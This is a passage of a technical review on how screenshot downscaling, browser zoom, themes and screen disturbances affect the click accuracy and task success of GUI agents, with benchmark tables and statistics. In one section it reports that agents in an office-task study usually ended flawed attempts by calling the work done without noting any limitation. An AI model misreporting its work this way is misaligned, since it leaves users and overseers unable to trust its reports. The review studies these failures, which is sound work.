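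These changes multiply, so the text height that reaches the model is the font size times the browser zoom, the display scaling and the shrink factor. The table applies this formula to 16-pixel text.

| Screen and settings | Height on screen | Image sent to the model | Height in that image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920×1080 | 16 | Full size | 16 |
| 1920×1080, 70% browser zoom | 11.2 | Full size | 11.2 |
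| 1920×1080 | 16 | 1456×819 | 12.1 |
| 1920×1080, 70% browser zoom | 11.2 | 1456×819 | 8.5 |
| 3840×2160, 200% display scaling | 32 | 1456×819 | 12.1 |
| 3840×2160, 100% display scaling | 16 | 1456×819 | 6.1 |
| 1920×1080 | 16 | 200,704 pixels | 5.0 |

A 4K display is therefore no worse for the agent than a full HD one if the user doubles the display scaling, as many people do to read comfortably. A 4K display at 100% scaling is risky because everything is already tiny before the harness shrinks it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reduces a 3456×2234 MacBook screen to about 1372×887 and has no setting to change this. If the text comes out too small, Anthropic similarly advises enlarging it in the app instead of changing the display resolution.

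### A whole screen in 256 tokens

Zhao and colleagues tested the most extreme row of that table by limiting the pixels that OS-Atlas and UGround received and rerunning both on ScreenSpot-v2. Their paper gives the lowest limit as "256x784 pixels", which means 256 tokens of 784 (28×28) pixels each, or 200,704 pixels in total, rather than the image's dimensions. This matches the 448×448 images that SeeClick, the oldest of their three models, takes as input.

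| Targets | OS-Atlas, full | OS-Atlas, reduced | UGround, full | UGround, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, text | 94.1% | 72.4% | 96.2% | 94.5% |
| Phone, icons | 73.0% | 41.2% | 83.9% | 70.1% |
| Desktop, text | 92.8% | 48.5% | 94.9% | 85.1% |
| Desktop, icons | 66.4% | 26.4% | 75.7% | 55.0% |
| Web, text | 89.3% | 43.2% | 91.9% | 65.8% |
| Web, icons | 78.3% | 37.4% | 78.3% | 50.7% |
| Average | 82.33% | 44.85% | 86.81% | 70.20% |

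OS-Atlas lost 37 points, compared with about 5 under blur, and UGround lost 17.

The photograph results predicted this order but underestimated the loss. They implied that shrinking pictures to a scale of 0.15 would lower the hit rate by about 13 points. The 256-token budget shrinks a full HD screen less than that, yet it lowered both models' scores by more.

Lost detail can't fully explain OS-Atlas's drop. On phone text, UGround lost under 2 points and OS-Atlas lost 22, with the same tasks, pixel budget and base model. The reduced screenshots evidently still contained enough detail to find nearly all of those targets. SeeClick scored 52% at this size, better than OS-Atlas, despite its older base model. A plausible explanation is that SeeClick learned to click on images of this size and OS-Atlas did not.

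Performance fell least on phones, probably because their buttons and text take up more of the screen. For both models, it fell far more on web page text than on phone text.

Shrinking also affects current models, though less severely. In GlassGround, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna lost 7 to 9 points.

### Image limits in current tools

How much an agent's screenshots are shrunk depends on the developer's limits. The table below uses Anthropic's published limits for its two image tiers and the limits in OpenAI's *Images and vision*, which uses 32×32-pixel patches and covers models up to GPT-5.5.

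| Model and setting | Limits | 1920×1080 becomes | 3840×2160 becomes | 16-pixel text on the 4K screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, standard tier | 1,568 pixels per side, 1,568 tokens | 1456×819 | 1456×819 | 6.1 |
| Claude, high-resolution tier | 2,576 pixels per side, 4,784 tokens | Unchanged | 2576×1449 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.5, "high" detail | 2,048 pixels per side, 2,500 patches | Unchanged | 2048×1152 | 8.5 |
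| GPT-5.5, "original" detail | 6,000 pixels per side, 10,000 patches | Unchanged | Unchanged | 16 |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's advice to developers seems to conflict at first. OpenAI recommends the "original" setting for computer use and advises against "high" and "low" ("low" gives the model a 512×512 version of the image). In May 2026, Anthropic recommended that developers always shrink screenshots before sending them, starting at 1280×720 for the Claude 4.6 models and 1920×1080 for Opus 4.7.

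But Anthropic's reason was mainly a coordinate mismatch. At the time, its interface shrank oversized screenshots without notice, so the model chose click coordinates on a smaller image than the one the harness applied them to. Anthropic calls this mismatch the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. Shrinking the screenshot first removed the mismatch, but that doesn't show that models do better with less detail. The current version of the tool returns an error for oversized screenshots instead of shrinking them.

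OpenAI and Anthropic both tell developers who shrink a screenshot to convert the coordinates back, and they recommend similar sizes. OpenAI reports strong results at 1440×900 and 1600×900, while Anthropic suggests 1280×800 or 1366×768 for web applications and advises against going above 1920×1080. Google's *Computer use* has a 1440×900 window in its example. Gemini's grid has 1,000 steps per side, so even on a 4K screen one step is less than 4 pixels across. Rounding alone should therefore rarely push a click off a 16-pixel checkbox.

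In Anthropic's internal tests, common resizing algorithms gave identical results, so the number of pixels left seems to matter much more than how the software blends them. Below 960×540, screenshots lose too much detail for models to identify small elements. Sonnet 4.6 handled heavy shrinking better than Opus 4.6, even though Opus is the stronger reasoner, so a more capable model isn't always the safer choice for small images.

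### Two meanings of high resolution

Vision researchers usually find that lower resolution hurts performance, and Zhao and colleagues found the same. But *DiMo-GUI* (2025), which describes a method for improving grounding, reports that accuracy drops significantly as screen resolution rises.

Zhao and colleagues reduced the number of pixels the model received from each screen, whereas the screens in *DiMo-GUI* have more pixels. At a fixed display scaling, each button then takes up a smaller share of the picture. A model with a limit on input size has to shrink such a screen more, and even a model without one has to search a larger image for the same small target.

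ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of professional desktop software on high-resolution screens, shows how large the effect might be. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GTA1-7B score between 89% and 92% on ScreenSpot-v2 but only 28%, 42% and 50% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Unfamiliar software probably explains part of that gap. Scores on ScreenSpot-Pro have risen, and Wang and colleagues cite a best result of 80.5% in April 2026.

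*RankGround* (2026) notes that methods developed for finding objects in photographs from a description transfer poorly to screenshots, partly because screenshot elements often occupy only a few pixels after resizing. Target sizes also differ sharply between screenshots and RefCOCO, a standard photograph dataset for this task.

An unfamiliar screen size can also cause errors. A model that writes a click as text must convert the image patch where it found the button into a pair of coordinates. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping*, argue that this conversion breaks down on high-resolution displays unlike those in the training data. They gave models extra tokens that mark known coordinates, like gridlines on a map, so that a model could adjust a nearby marker's coordinates instead of producing a position from scratch. Accuracy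 improved on three benchmarks, with the largest gains on high-resolution screens.

Anthropic tried a similar-sounding approach, drawing a coordinate grid on the screenshot, and saw no reliable gain, possibly because the model has to read a drawn grid from the image, while the extra tokens are part of its input format. Either way, the failure would occur even on a sharp screenshot, so tests with blur could not have predicted it.

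### The same pages at 70% zoom

GUI-Perturbed is the most careful published test of browser zoom. Wang and colleagues took 390 steps from recorded web tasks and rendered each page in four versions: unchanged, at 70% zoom, with smaller text, and restyled. For every target, they gave a direct instruction that names it ("Click on 'Submit' button") and a relational one that describes where it is ("Click on the button above 'Email'").

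The three models were Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two derived from it. UI-TARS-1.5-7B had much more training on interfaces, and GTA1-7B is UI-TARS with added reinforcement learning on clicks. Each model answered with and without writing out its reasoning. Three models, two kinds of instruction and two ways of answering gave 12 comparisons for each page change, each with 390 matched pairs.

To decide whether a change did real harm, Wang and colleagues used McNemar's test. The test ignores every item whose outcome stayed the same and compares $b$, the number of hits that became misses, with $c$, the number of misses that became hits:

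$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c}$$

If the change made no difference on average, $b$ and $c$ should be about equal. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

| Change to the page | Hit to miss | Miss to hit | Flip rate | Drop in points | Significant comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | 5.2 | 9 of 12 |
| New style, buttons reordered | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | 1.2 | 1 of 12 |
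| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | 0.7 | 0 of 12 |

One significant result in 12 is about what chance would produce, so the separate tests are little evidence that restyling does harm. Pooling all 12 gives a value of about 4.7, just above the threshold, but this overstates the evidence because every comparison uses the same 390 steps. Restyling may cause a small loss, but Wang and colleagues have not established one.

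The style result is also weak evidence about color, because a failure could come from either the new look or the new button order.

The smaller-text result is also weaker evidence than it looks. The text shrank by at most a fifth, compared with 30% at 70% zoom, and small print hardly shrank at all. Models might still fail on text at half its normal size.

Zoom lowered accuracy for every model and both kinds of instruction:

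| Model | Direct, 100% zoom | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational, 100% zoom | Relational, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 89.2% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 83.6% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 84.9% | 35.0% | 29.6% |

Rewording the instruction affected accuracy far more than changing the zoom did. Replacing the target's name with a description of its position lowered accuracy by 27 to 56 points on unchanged pages, and image corruption benchmarks include no equivalent change. UI-TARS did worse than its base model on these relational instructions, although it did better on direct ones.

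On direct instructions, zoom lowered the hit rate by between 3 and 6 points. The photograph results would have predicted roughly this loss. Shrinking photographs to three quarters of their size lowered models' scores by less than 3 points, which converts to less than about 6 points of hit rate. But the agreement may be a coincidence, because the shrunken photographs lost detail and the zoomed pages did not. Wang and colleagues did not test ordinary screenshots shrunk to 70%, which would have shown whether the two changes do similar harm.

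### Why the drop and the flip rate differ

Zoom and restyling changed almost the same number of outcomes, yet zoom lowered accuracy about four times as much. With $n$ matched pairs, the two measures are

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{b + c}{n}, \qquad \text{drop} = \frac{b - c}{n}$$

The flip rate counts new misses and new hits together, while the drop in accuracy reflects only the difference between them. Restyling produced nearly equal numbers of each, but zooming produced twice as many new misses as new hits.

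Shrinking everything on a page turned 241 misses into hits, possibly because the models were often almost equally likely to choose either of two similar buttons. In such cases, almost any change to the page can turn a miss into a hit or a hit into a miss. Relational instructions flipped more often than direct ones for every model and every page change, which fits this explanation because they were much harder for the models.

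Some of the flips might have nothing to do with the page changes. A model that picks its words partly at random can answer differently when it sees the same screenshot twice, and Wang and colleagues publish no flip rate for unchanged pages. The pipeline also chooses the landmark for a relational instruction after it has altered the page. Reordering the buttons could change which element is nearest, and therefore the wording of the instruction. This would raise the flip rate for restyled pages.

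The drop in accuracy is better for estimating how many clicks will miss on average, but it can hide a problem for anyone who runs the same task every day. Across the 12 comparisons, the models hit about 3,250 of the 4,680 targets on unchanged pages. Zooming out turned 15% of those hits into misses, and restyling did the same to 12%. A developer who tested a workflow before a redesign could find that roughly one in eight of the clicks that had worked now missed, even though a benchmark showed almost no loss. Corruption benchmarks that publish only average accuracy would not show this either.

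### Remembered positions or smaller targets

Wang and colleagues found that clicks landed on targets' old positions, and they conclude that the models memorize where elements appear at a fixed scale. If a page shrinks to 70% of its size toward its top left corner, a button at (1000, 600) moves to (700, 420), but a model that relied on memory would still click near (1000, 600).

A simpler explanation is that each target has about half its former area at 70% zoom, so a click that is slightly off is more likely to miss it. The zoomed-out page may also show about twice as much content, which gives the model more wrong elements to choose from.

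The results on restyled pages are evidence against memory as the main cause. Reordering buttons changes their positions without shrinking the page, so a model that relied on remembered positions should have done consistently worse, but the drop was only about 1 point. This evidence isn't decisive, because reordering may move a button only a short distance and may not move other kinds of target at all.

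Zooming out reduced the models' hits by 4–7% on direct instructions and 11–15% on relational ones, even though both types pointed to the same targets, which shrank by the same amount. Smaller targets therefore don't fully explain the losses. If slightly inaccurate clicks were the only problem, the two reductions should have been similar. But a relational instruction also requires the model to find a landmark, which shrank too.

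The clicks on old positions are the best evidence for memory, but Wang and colleagues don't say how many there were. They measured how far clicks landed from their targets but report only that they found no further trends in these distances. Counting the misses near the old and new positions would do much to settle whether memory or target size is the main cause. So would a test at 130% zoom, which moves the targets but also enlarges them. Accuracy should fall if memory is the main cause, and hold steady or rise if target size is.

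Anthropic advises developers to zoom in the browser or raise the interface scaling when targets are small, and says that even a modest enlargement has a disproportionate effect on reliability. It publishes no figures for this effect, and the advice concerns Claude models, which might rely less on remembered positions than the three 7B models do.

### Cropping and enlarging part of the screen

Methods that zoom in on a screenshot also test the memory explanation. They usually get a first guess from the model, crop the area around it, enlarge the crop and run the model again on the result. This makes the target bigger, but also moves it to a position in the image that has little to do with its usual place on the page. A model that depended heavily on remembered positions should do worse on the crop.

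Models locate small targets more accurately when the screenshot is cropped around them. *UI-Zoomer* (2026) takes several predictions from the model and crops only when they disagree, using a wider crop when the predictions are further apart. It improved accuracy by up to 13.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro, 10.3% on UI-Vision, and 4.2% on ScreenSpot-v2. *BAMI* (2026) crops in several stages and also reports better precision on high-resolution screens and small targets.

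Cropping every time can be harmful, though. In *AdaZoom-GUI* (2026), a model scored 91.6% when it always zoomed in and 94.5% when it zoomed in only where needed. In a comparison in *UI-Zoomer*, adding *DiMo-GUI*'s zooming method lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 77.2% and raised the running time from 36 minutes to almost 7 hours. *Zoom in, Click out* (2025) found that zooming helps in some cases and makes predictions unstable in others.

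*AdaZoom-GUI* attributes the harm from zooming to a further loss of information when the original image already has a low resolution. But enlarging a crop doesn't remove detail from it, so the missing information is more likely to be what lay outside the crop. A switch labeled "On", for example, is hard to interpret without the heading above it. Cropping may also make the usual position of such a switch on the page less useful to the model.

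Position therefore seems to help these models but not to be essential. Half of the original screen may be enough for a model to find a tiny icon once the icon is large enough to see. A target that was already easy to see gains nothing from a crop and can lose the context that identified it. These results come from different models and screens than the 70% zoom result, but they fit the smaller-target explanation of it better than the strong claim that models memorize positions.

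Cropping is starting to need less computation. *RankGround* uses a small separate model to choose the region, so the large model runs only once. Claude's zoom action lets the model choose the region itself. None of these methods can recover detail that the screenshot never contained, so they help most when the harness keeps the full-size image and shrinks only the copy it sends to the model.

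## From a missed click to a failed task

In Wang and colleagues' zoom test, UI-TARS-1.5-7B hit 91.0% of directly named targets at normal size and 84.9% at 70% zoom. But most tasks take several clicks, and someone who asks an agent to book a train ticket cares whether the whole task succeeds.

Suppose a task takes $n$ clicks, the agent hits each target with probability $p$ regardless of what happened before, and a single miss ruins the task. The agent then succeeds with probability $p^n$. If zooming out lowers the hit rate to $p'$, retention on the whole task is

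$$\frac{(p')^n}{p^n} = \left(\frac{p'}{p}\right)^n$$

| Clicks in the task | Success at 100% zoom | Success at 70% zoom | Drop in points | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.0% | 84.9% | 6.1 | 93% |
| 5 | 62.4% | 44.1% | 18.3 | 71% |
| 10 | 38.9% | 19.5% | 19.5 | 50% |
| 20 | 15.2% | 3.8% | 11.4 | 25% |

With ten clicks, the success rate halves, from 39% to 19%. Retention keeps falling as tasks get longer, but the drop in percentage points peaks at eight clicks and then shrinks, because the agent fails most long tasks anyway. So if an agent already does badly on a benchmark, its score can drop only a little, even if the change did a lot of harm.

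### Why real agents depart from the formula

An agent takes a new screenshot after each click, so it may see that nothing happened and try again. If the agent gets one independent second attempt after every miss, the ten-click success rates become 92% and 79%, and the drop shrinks to about 13 points.

Retrying works only if the agent notices the miss and the miss did no harm. A click on blank space usually does nothing, but a click on "Delete" instead of "Archive" may be hard to undo. Agents don't always change their approach, either. UI-TARS often got stuck repeating actions in the dark theme of OpenApps.

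Errors also tend to cluster. If all the misses fell in the same few tasks, such as those in one app with tiny icons, the agent would complete 91% of tasks at normal size and 85% at 70% zoom, the same 6-point drop as for a single click. But clustering makes retries less useful, since an agent that misjudges an icon once will probably misjudge it again.

Some agents also read the accessibility tree and can click an element by its reference number, so their hit rate may hardly depend on the zoom level.

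Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) provides some evidence on how current models' errors behave. The company, which benchmarks AI models, ran agents on 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint for the web. The agents could see the documents only through screenshots, and the best scored 98%. Most tasks allow 120 turns, and if a single missed click made a task fail, even a 1% miss rate would cut the success rate over fifty clicks to 61%. So these agents either miss very rarely or correct nearly all of their misses.

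The remaining errors were harder to correct. For four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses came from items the model got wrong on every attempt. Agents also rarely reported their errors. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent ended by describing the work as done and mentioned no limitation.

Missed clicks caused only a minority of these errors. Artificial Analysis audited seven models and found that misreading the screen caused 48% to 100% of each model's lost points. Five models lost no points to clicking, typing or saving. A missed click often leaves visible evidence, such as a dialog that didn't open, but a misread invoice number leaves none. For the strongest agents, research on how blur and small text affect reading may therefore be more relevant than research on how they affect grounding.

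### Nine disturbances on desktop tasks

AgentHijack is probably the closest thing to a corruption benchmark for whole tasks. Sun and colleagues tested nine models on OSWorld's desktop tasks, with and without each of nine disturbances. The averages in the last column come from their published scores.

| Condition | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 24.21% | 11.1% |
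| Marks on the screen | 23.31% | 9.2% |
| Subtitles on the screen | 22.75% | 9.6% |
| Accidental click | 22.54% | 8.0% |
| Lost network connection | 22.02% | 8.8% |
| Minimized window | 20.84% | 8.0% |
| Overlapping apps | 19.25% | 7.9% |
| Resolution change | 11.69% | 6.9% |
| Login request | 10.48% | 5.9% |
| Pop-ups | 10.28% | 5.6% |

Changing the resolution cut UI-TARS's successes by more than half, while drawing marks over the desktop lowered its score by less than a percentage point. With 369 tasks, chance alone could move a score near 24% by about 4 percentage points in either direction. Only the resolution change, login requests and pop-ups clearly lowered UI-TARS's score.

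This agrees with the photograph results, in which spatial changes did the most damage. Retention under the resolution change was 48%, close to the 50% in the ten-click example. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because a resolution change differs from a 70% zoom.

The cause may have been errors in converting positions to coordinates rather than lost detail. In case studies, Sun and colleagues saw clicks land away from their targets after a resolution change. UI-TARS-1.5-7B has the architecture of Qwen2.5-VL, which came out before the Qwen Team switched to a coordinate scale that doesn't depend on image size. Conversion errors could produce the same misses on a sharp screenshot.

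GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro are old models, and they completed only 4–8% of tasks even without a disturbance. Claude's drop from 4.23% to 2.54% under a resolution change is a difference of about six tasks. The step limit, which the paper gives as 15 in one place and 10 in another, also left little room for retries.

Sun and colleagues report that UI-TARS averaged 18.74% under corruption, but that average includes the undisturbed score. The nine disturbances alone average 18.1%.

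### Forty-two disturbances on newer models

The seven agents in RealGUINoise run on much newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Wu and colleagues gave them 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks, with 42 types of noise. Noise lowered every agent's Pass@3, the share of tasks completed in at least one of three runs, by 13.8% to 78.6% relative to its score without noise.

Neither end of that range is much evidence about vision. OpenManus had the smallest loss, but it received no images in this test. The phone agent AppAgent had the largest, falling from 14 to 3 completed tasks out of 35.

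Timing problems, such as slow loading and incoming calls, caused the largest loss, at 35.3%. Misleading or ambiguous content caused a loss of 26.7%, controls that behave unexpectedly 23.1%, and visual noise only 16.0%. These figures are not shares of a single total, but if the four categories had equally many tasks and the same clean success rate, visual noise would account for about a sixth of the failures caused by all four.

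The two phone agents each completed 14 tasks in clean conditions, and their published losses are only possible if eight of those tasks were in the visual category. AppAgent lost five of the eight visual tasks and all six of the others. Mobile-Agent-E lost one of the eight and four of the other six. So 10 of the 16 lost tasks came from calls, notifications and the on-screen keyboard, which no image corruption imitates.

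Even the visual category includes things that cover the page, such as cookie banners, advertisements and pop-ups with tiny close buttons. Embedding another web page in a frame, which also counts as visual, left the agents with no successes.

Losses from visual noise varied widely between agents.

| Agent | What it receives | How it selects a target | Loss under visual noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use | Screenshot | Coordinates | 6.6% |
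| Self-Operating Computer | Screenshot | Coordinates | 10.1% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | Screenshot, recognized text and icons | Coordinates | 12.5% |
| WebVoyager | Labeled screenshot and element text | Element | 20.0% |
| Browser-Use | Screenshot and page structure | Element | 41.4% |
| AppAgent | Labeled screenshot and list of elements | Element | 62.5% |
| OpenManus | Tool output without images | Tool call | 6.2% |

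The only pure screenshot agents here, Claude Computer Use and Self-Operating Computer, failed 7–10% of the visual tasks they could otherwise complete. This is among the best evidence on how current screenshot agents cope with visual changes, although it combines font and color changes with pop-ups.

Pass@3 also makes agents look steadier than they are. If an agent's success rate on a single run falls from 80% to 60%, its Pass@3 falls only from 99% to 94%, assuming the three runs are independent.

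RealGUINoise includes two changes similar to zooming out. "Font Size" shrinks the text on web pages, and "Font Scale" shrinks both text and interface elements in phone apps. Wu and colleagues count both toward the visual average without singling out either. With 35 phone tasks spread over seven types of noise, a separate result for Font Scale would rest on about five tasks per agent, too few to be useful.

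Another change, "Invert Brightness", inverts a page's colors and dims it to imitate an inverted display setting. This may be the same change as "Night Washout", which barely hurt agents' performance. If so, current agents can complete tasks on inverted screens almost as well as on ordinary ones, at least when they have three tries.

Under noise, agents often reached the goal by a different route. Wu and colleagues counted the steps they would have to add, remove or replace to turn an agent's clean run into its noisy one, then divided by the length of the clean run. Visual noise had the highest ratio of the four categories, 1.15, despite causing the smallest loss. Even when both runs succeeded, the ratio averaged 0.81 across all kinds of noise. This suggests that agents often recover from visual changes, and the ten-click formula doesn't include recovery. But two clean runs of the same task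 can also differ, so not all of the difference is due to noise.

A detour can also do harm that success rates alone would not show. Claude Computer Use avoided unsafe actions in 98.6% of clean runs but only 78.6% of noisy ones.

### How many runs a comparison needs

An agent can succeed at a task and then fail it on the next run, with nothing deliberately changed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated runs on OSWorld to examine three causes: randomness during execution, ambiguous instructions, and variation in the agent's behavior. Making the model always choose its most likely words doesn't remove the variation.

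The screen is one source of randomness. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026), which describes a way to improve an agent's harness, found that the first screenshots already differed between clean restarts a minute apart. Clocks, notifications, cursor animation and the smoothing of letter edges all vary. In one example, two runs took the same first four steps, then diverged and received opposite scores.

A test of dark mode or zoom therefore needs repeated runs, and three are not enough for a single task. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the Wilson interval for the success rate on one task. If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat{p}$ of $R$ runs, the 95% interval is

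$$\frac{2R\hat{p} + z^2 \pm z\sqrt{z^2 + 4R\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}}{2(R + z^2)}$$

with $z = 1.96$. An agent that succeeds in three runs out of three could have a true success rate as low as 44%. After 20 successes in 20 runs, the lower limit is 84%. The more common formula gives an interval of zero width in both cases. In simulations with three runs, it contained the true rate only 25% of the time.

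D'Oro and colleagues ran each model 20 times on each of 387 kinds of task. They object to Pass@3 and similar scores, which count a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds. These scores suit code generation, where a developer can test several programs and keep the one that works, but an agent's failed attempt may already have sent the wrong email.

Smaller effects take more runs to detect. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, an 80% chance of a significant result requires about 90 runs in each theme if the success rate falls from 70% to 50%. If it falls only to 65%, the test needs nearly 1,400 runs in each theme, or almost four passes through OSWorld. Using the same tasks in both themes lowers these numbers, while including many similar tasks from one app raises them. A small test would detect UI-TARS's 63-point drop in OpenApps, but not the losses of a few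 points that the skeptic expects from dark mode.

D'Oro and colleagues compared themes on DigiWorld, their set of 15 purpose-built phone apps. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate changed by an average of 16 percentage points between configurations that differed only in theme. Changing the data in the app made a difference of 17 points, and changing the starting screen made a difference of 14.

The 16-point average doesn't measure harm from dark mode, because it ignores which theme did better and the themes also differ in fonts and spacing. Chance probably explains much of it, too. For a task that succeeds half the time, two sets of 20 runs in the same theme would differ by about 13 points on average.

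Repeated runs can't help if the benchmark doesn't require an agent to look at the screen. D'Oro and colleagues recorded successful OSWorld runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and replayed the clicks and keystrokes with a script that used no screenshots. The script completed 71.1% of tasks, compared with 70.6% for the model, because each OSWorld task always starts from the same state. On DigiWorld, where the data, theme and starting screen vary, the script completed 6.9% of tasks and the model 45.7%.

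This makes the AgentHijack results harder to interpret. A script that runs without using the screenshot would be unaffected by marks on the screen but would fail if the resolution changed. UI-TARS showed a milder version of this pattern, so some of its drop in performance could come from relying on remembered positions that no longer applied.

### Where frontier agents stand

OSWorld scores have risen far above those in AgentHijack, with Claude Opus 4.6 reaching 70.6%. Developers now also use OSWorld 2.0, which has longer tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for that model, at roughly 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, at roughly 75 minutes. According to Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0*, a page that tracks results, GPT-5.6 Sol's score is the share of checkpoints reached, and agents complete a much smaller share of tasks in full. GPT-6 Astra's score therefore does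 not mean that it finishes 73% of the tasks.

Grounding improved much more between these two models than whole-task performance did. MindStudio, a software company, lists their ScreenSpot-Pro scores as 76.9% and 92.7%. If a task were ten independent clicks of that difficulty, the success rate would have risen from 7% to 47%, but the OSWorld 2.0 score rose by only 7 points. Partial credit narrows the gap, and most clicks in ordinary tasks are probably easier than those in ScreenSpot-Pro. Still, missed clicks seem to explain only part of the remaining failures, and a change in grounding accuracy poorly predicts how much whole-task performance will change.

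No developer appears to publish scores for the same tasks under different themes or zoom levels. OpenAI reports GPT-6 Astra's computer-use scores on Agents' Last Exam, ScreenSpot-Pro and OSWorld, and OSWorld starts each task from a fixed screen. Artificial Analysis looked for fair ways to make its office tasks hard enough to separate the top models on browser use, and found none. Its list of approaches includes removing shortcuts and adding more of whatever had caused failures, but it doesn't mention switching Office to dark mode or changing the zoom.

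## Whether more robust vision-language models make more robust agents

A developer whose agent misses buttons in dark mode or at an unusual zoom level can wait for a better general model or train the current one on those settings.

The argument for waiting is that new models may learn to tolerate different themes and scaling without special effort, because each is trained on more of the web, which already contains dark pages, phone layouts and badly compressed images. Taori and colleagues' results on photographs give this some support. Ordinary accuracy was the best predictor of accuracy on new kinds of picture, and most methods designed for robustness didn't help there.

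The argument for special training is that networks tend to learn to handle only the particular changes in their training data. UI-TARS-1.5-7B makes it harder to expect tolerance without such training. According to Wang and colleagues, the published training recipe for the UI-TARS models includes 18.4 million interface elements from websites, phones and desktops. UI-TARS-1.5-7B still lost nearly all its successes in OpenApps' dark theme on a full HD screen.

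### Accuracy and robustness across models

The AgentHijack scores published by Sun and colleagues show how well each model performs under disturbances and what share of its accuracy it keeps. The averages and retention figures below come from those scores.

| Model | Undisturbed | Average of nine disturbances | Retention | Retention, resolution change only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.2% | 18.1% | 75% | 48% |
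| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 22.4% | 16.4% | 73% | 64% |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 16.2% | 12.8% | 79% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.0% | 7.1% | 64% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 5.6% | 69% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 3.5% | 65% | 90% |
| GLM-4.5V | 4.2% | 2.9% | 69% | 87% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.2% | 2.3% | 53% | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 4.0% | 1.4% | 35% | 41% |

The nine models rank in the same order with and without disturbances, and the two sets of scores have a correlation above 0.99. Someone choosing an agent from this list could have used the undisturbed scores alone.

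Retention is much harder to predict. Its correlation with the undisturbed score is 0.64 across all nine disturbances and −0.35 for the resolution change. With only nine models, neither correlation is significant at the 5% level, which would require a magnitude above about 0.67. Retention is also very uncertain for the weakest models because they completed only about 15 tasks without disturbances.

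The order was easy to preserve here because the best model's score was six times the worst one's. In GlassGround, the ten open models scored nearly the same on clean screenshots, and their order changed considerably on camera images. The two closed models still kept more of their accuracy than the open ones did on average. Stronger models can therefore lose less accuracy as a group even when small differences in clean accuracy don't help a buyer choose between models.

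Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, cites a benchmark called MMRobustBench for the finding that robustness and accuracy are only weakly correlated. The benchmark reportedly covers 14 visual corruptions and seven sets of questions. Erol's reference has no identifying number and the original is hard to trace, so the finding deserves little weight on its own. It is compatible with the table above if "robustness" means how much a model's score drops on corrupted images, not the score itself.

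Erol's own blur test is too small to help much. It used a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B compressed to four bits per parameter and SmolVLM2-500M, which has about a fifteenth as many parameters. The test set was 100 images that both models had described or answered questions about correctly. After a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, each model got three wrong. The uncompressed Qwen model stayed at 97% with and without blur, and Erol takes this as a sign that compression makes a model more sensitive. However, the images were chosen so that the compressed model started at 100%, which meant its score could only fall, while the uncompressed model's score could also rise. The effect of compression is worth a larger test, since people who run agents on their own computers often use compressed models.

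### When the stronger model falls behind

Severe damage can reverse a ranking completely. Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, applied ImageNet-C-style corruptions to the images of 11 benchmarks. Before testing their training method, they measured two baseline models: LLaVA-1.5, an older design with a CLIP encoder, and the much stronger Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At severity 5, the harshest setting, noise had this effect:

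| Questions about | LLaVA-1.5, clean | Qwen2.5-VL, clean | LLaVA-1.5, noise | Qwen2.5-VL, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (VQAv2) | 76.7 | 82.2 | 69.4 | 58.8 |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 46.1 | 81.8 | 35.0 | 34.1 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 18.1 | 83.0 | 13.2 | 23.4 |

Qwen2.5-VL led by 36 points on text in clean photographs, but noise removed the entire lead. On everyday photographs it fell more than 10 points behind.

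One possible reason is image size. This version of LLaVA-1.5 works on images of 336×336 pixels, and shrinking a larger photograph to that size averages neighboring pixels, which removes much of the noise. The newer Qwen2.5-VL can work close to full resolution, which lets it read small text but may also make it more sensitive to noise, because less of the noise is averaged away.

This is a poor reason to prefer LLaVA-1.5 for a screenshot agent, because screenshots rarely contain heavy noise and LLaVA-1.5 reads text poorly. But it does show that which model counts as robust can depend on the choice of corruption. How much models differ under mild changes also depends on the questions. Saxena and colleagues report that 65% to 90% of low-severity changes were harmless on MMBench, depending on the model, compared with about 30% to 95% on MMMU-Pro.

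Accuracy can also hide changes in how a model reaches its answers. *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* (2025) tested 13 models and found that the structure of their predictions got worse under corruption even where accuracy rose slightly. Wang and colleagues' flip rates show something similar for clicks.

### Transfer between kinds of change

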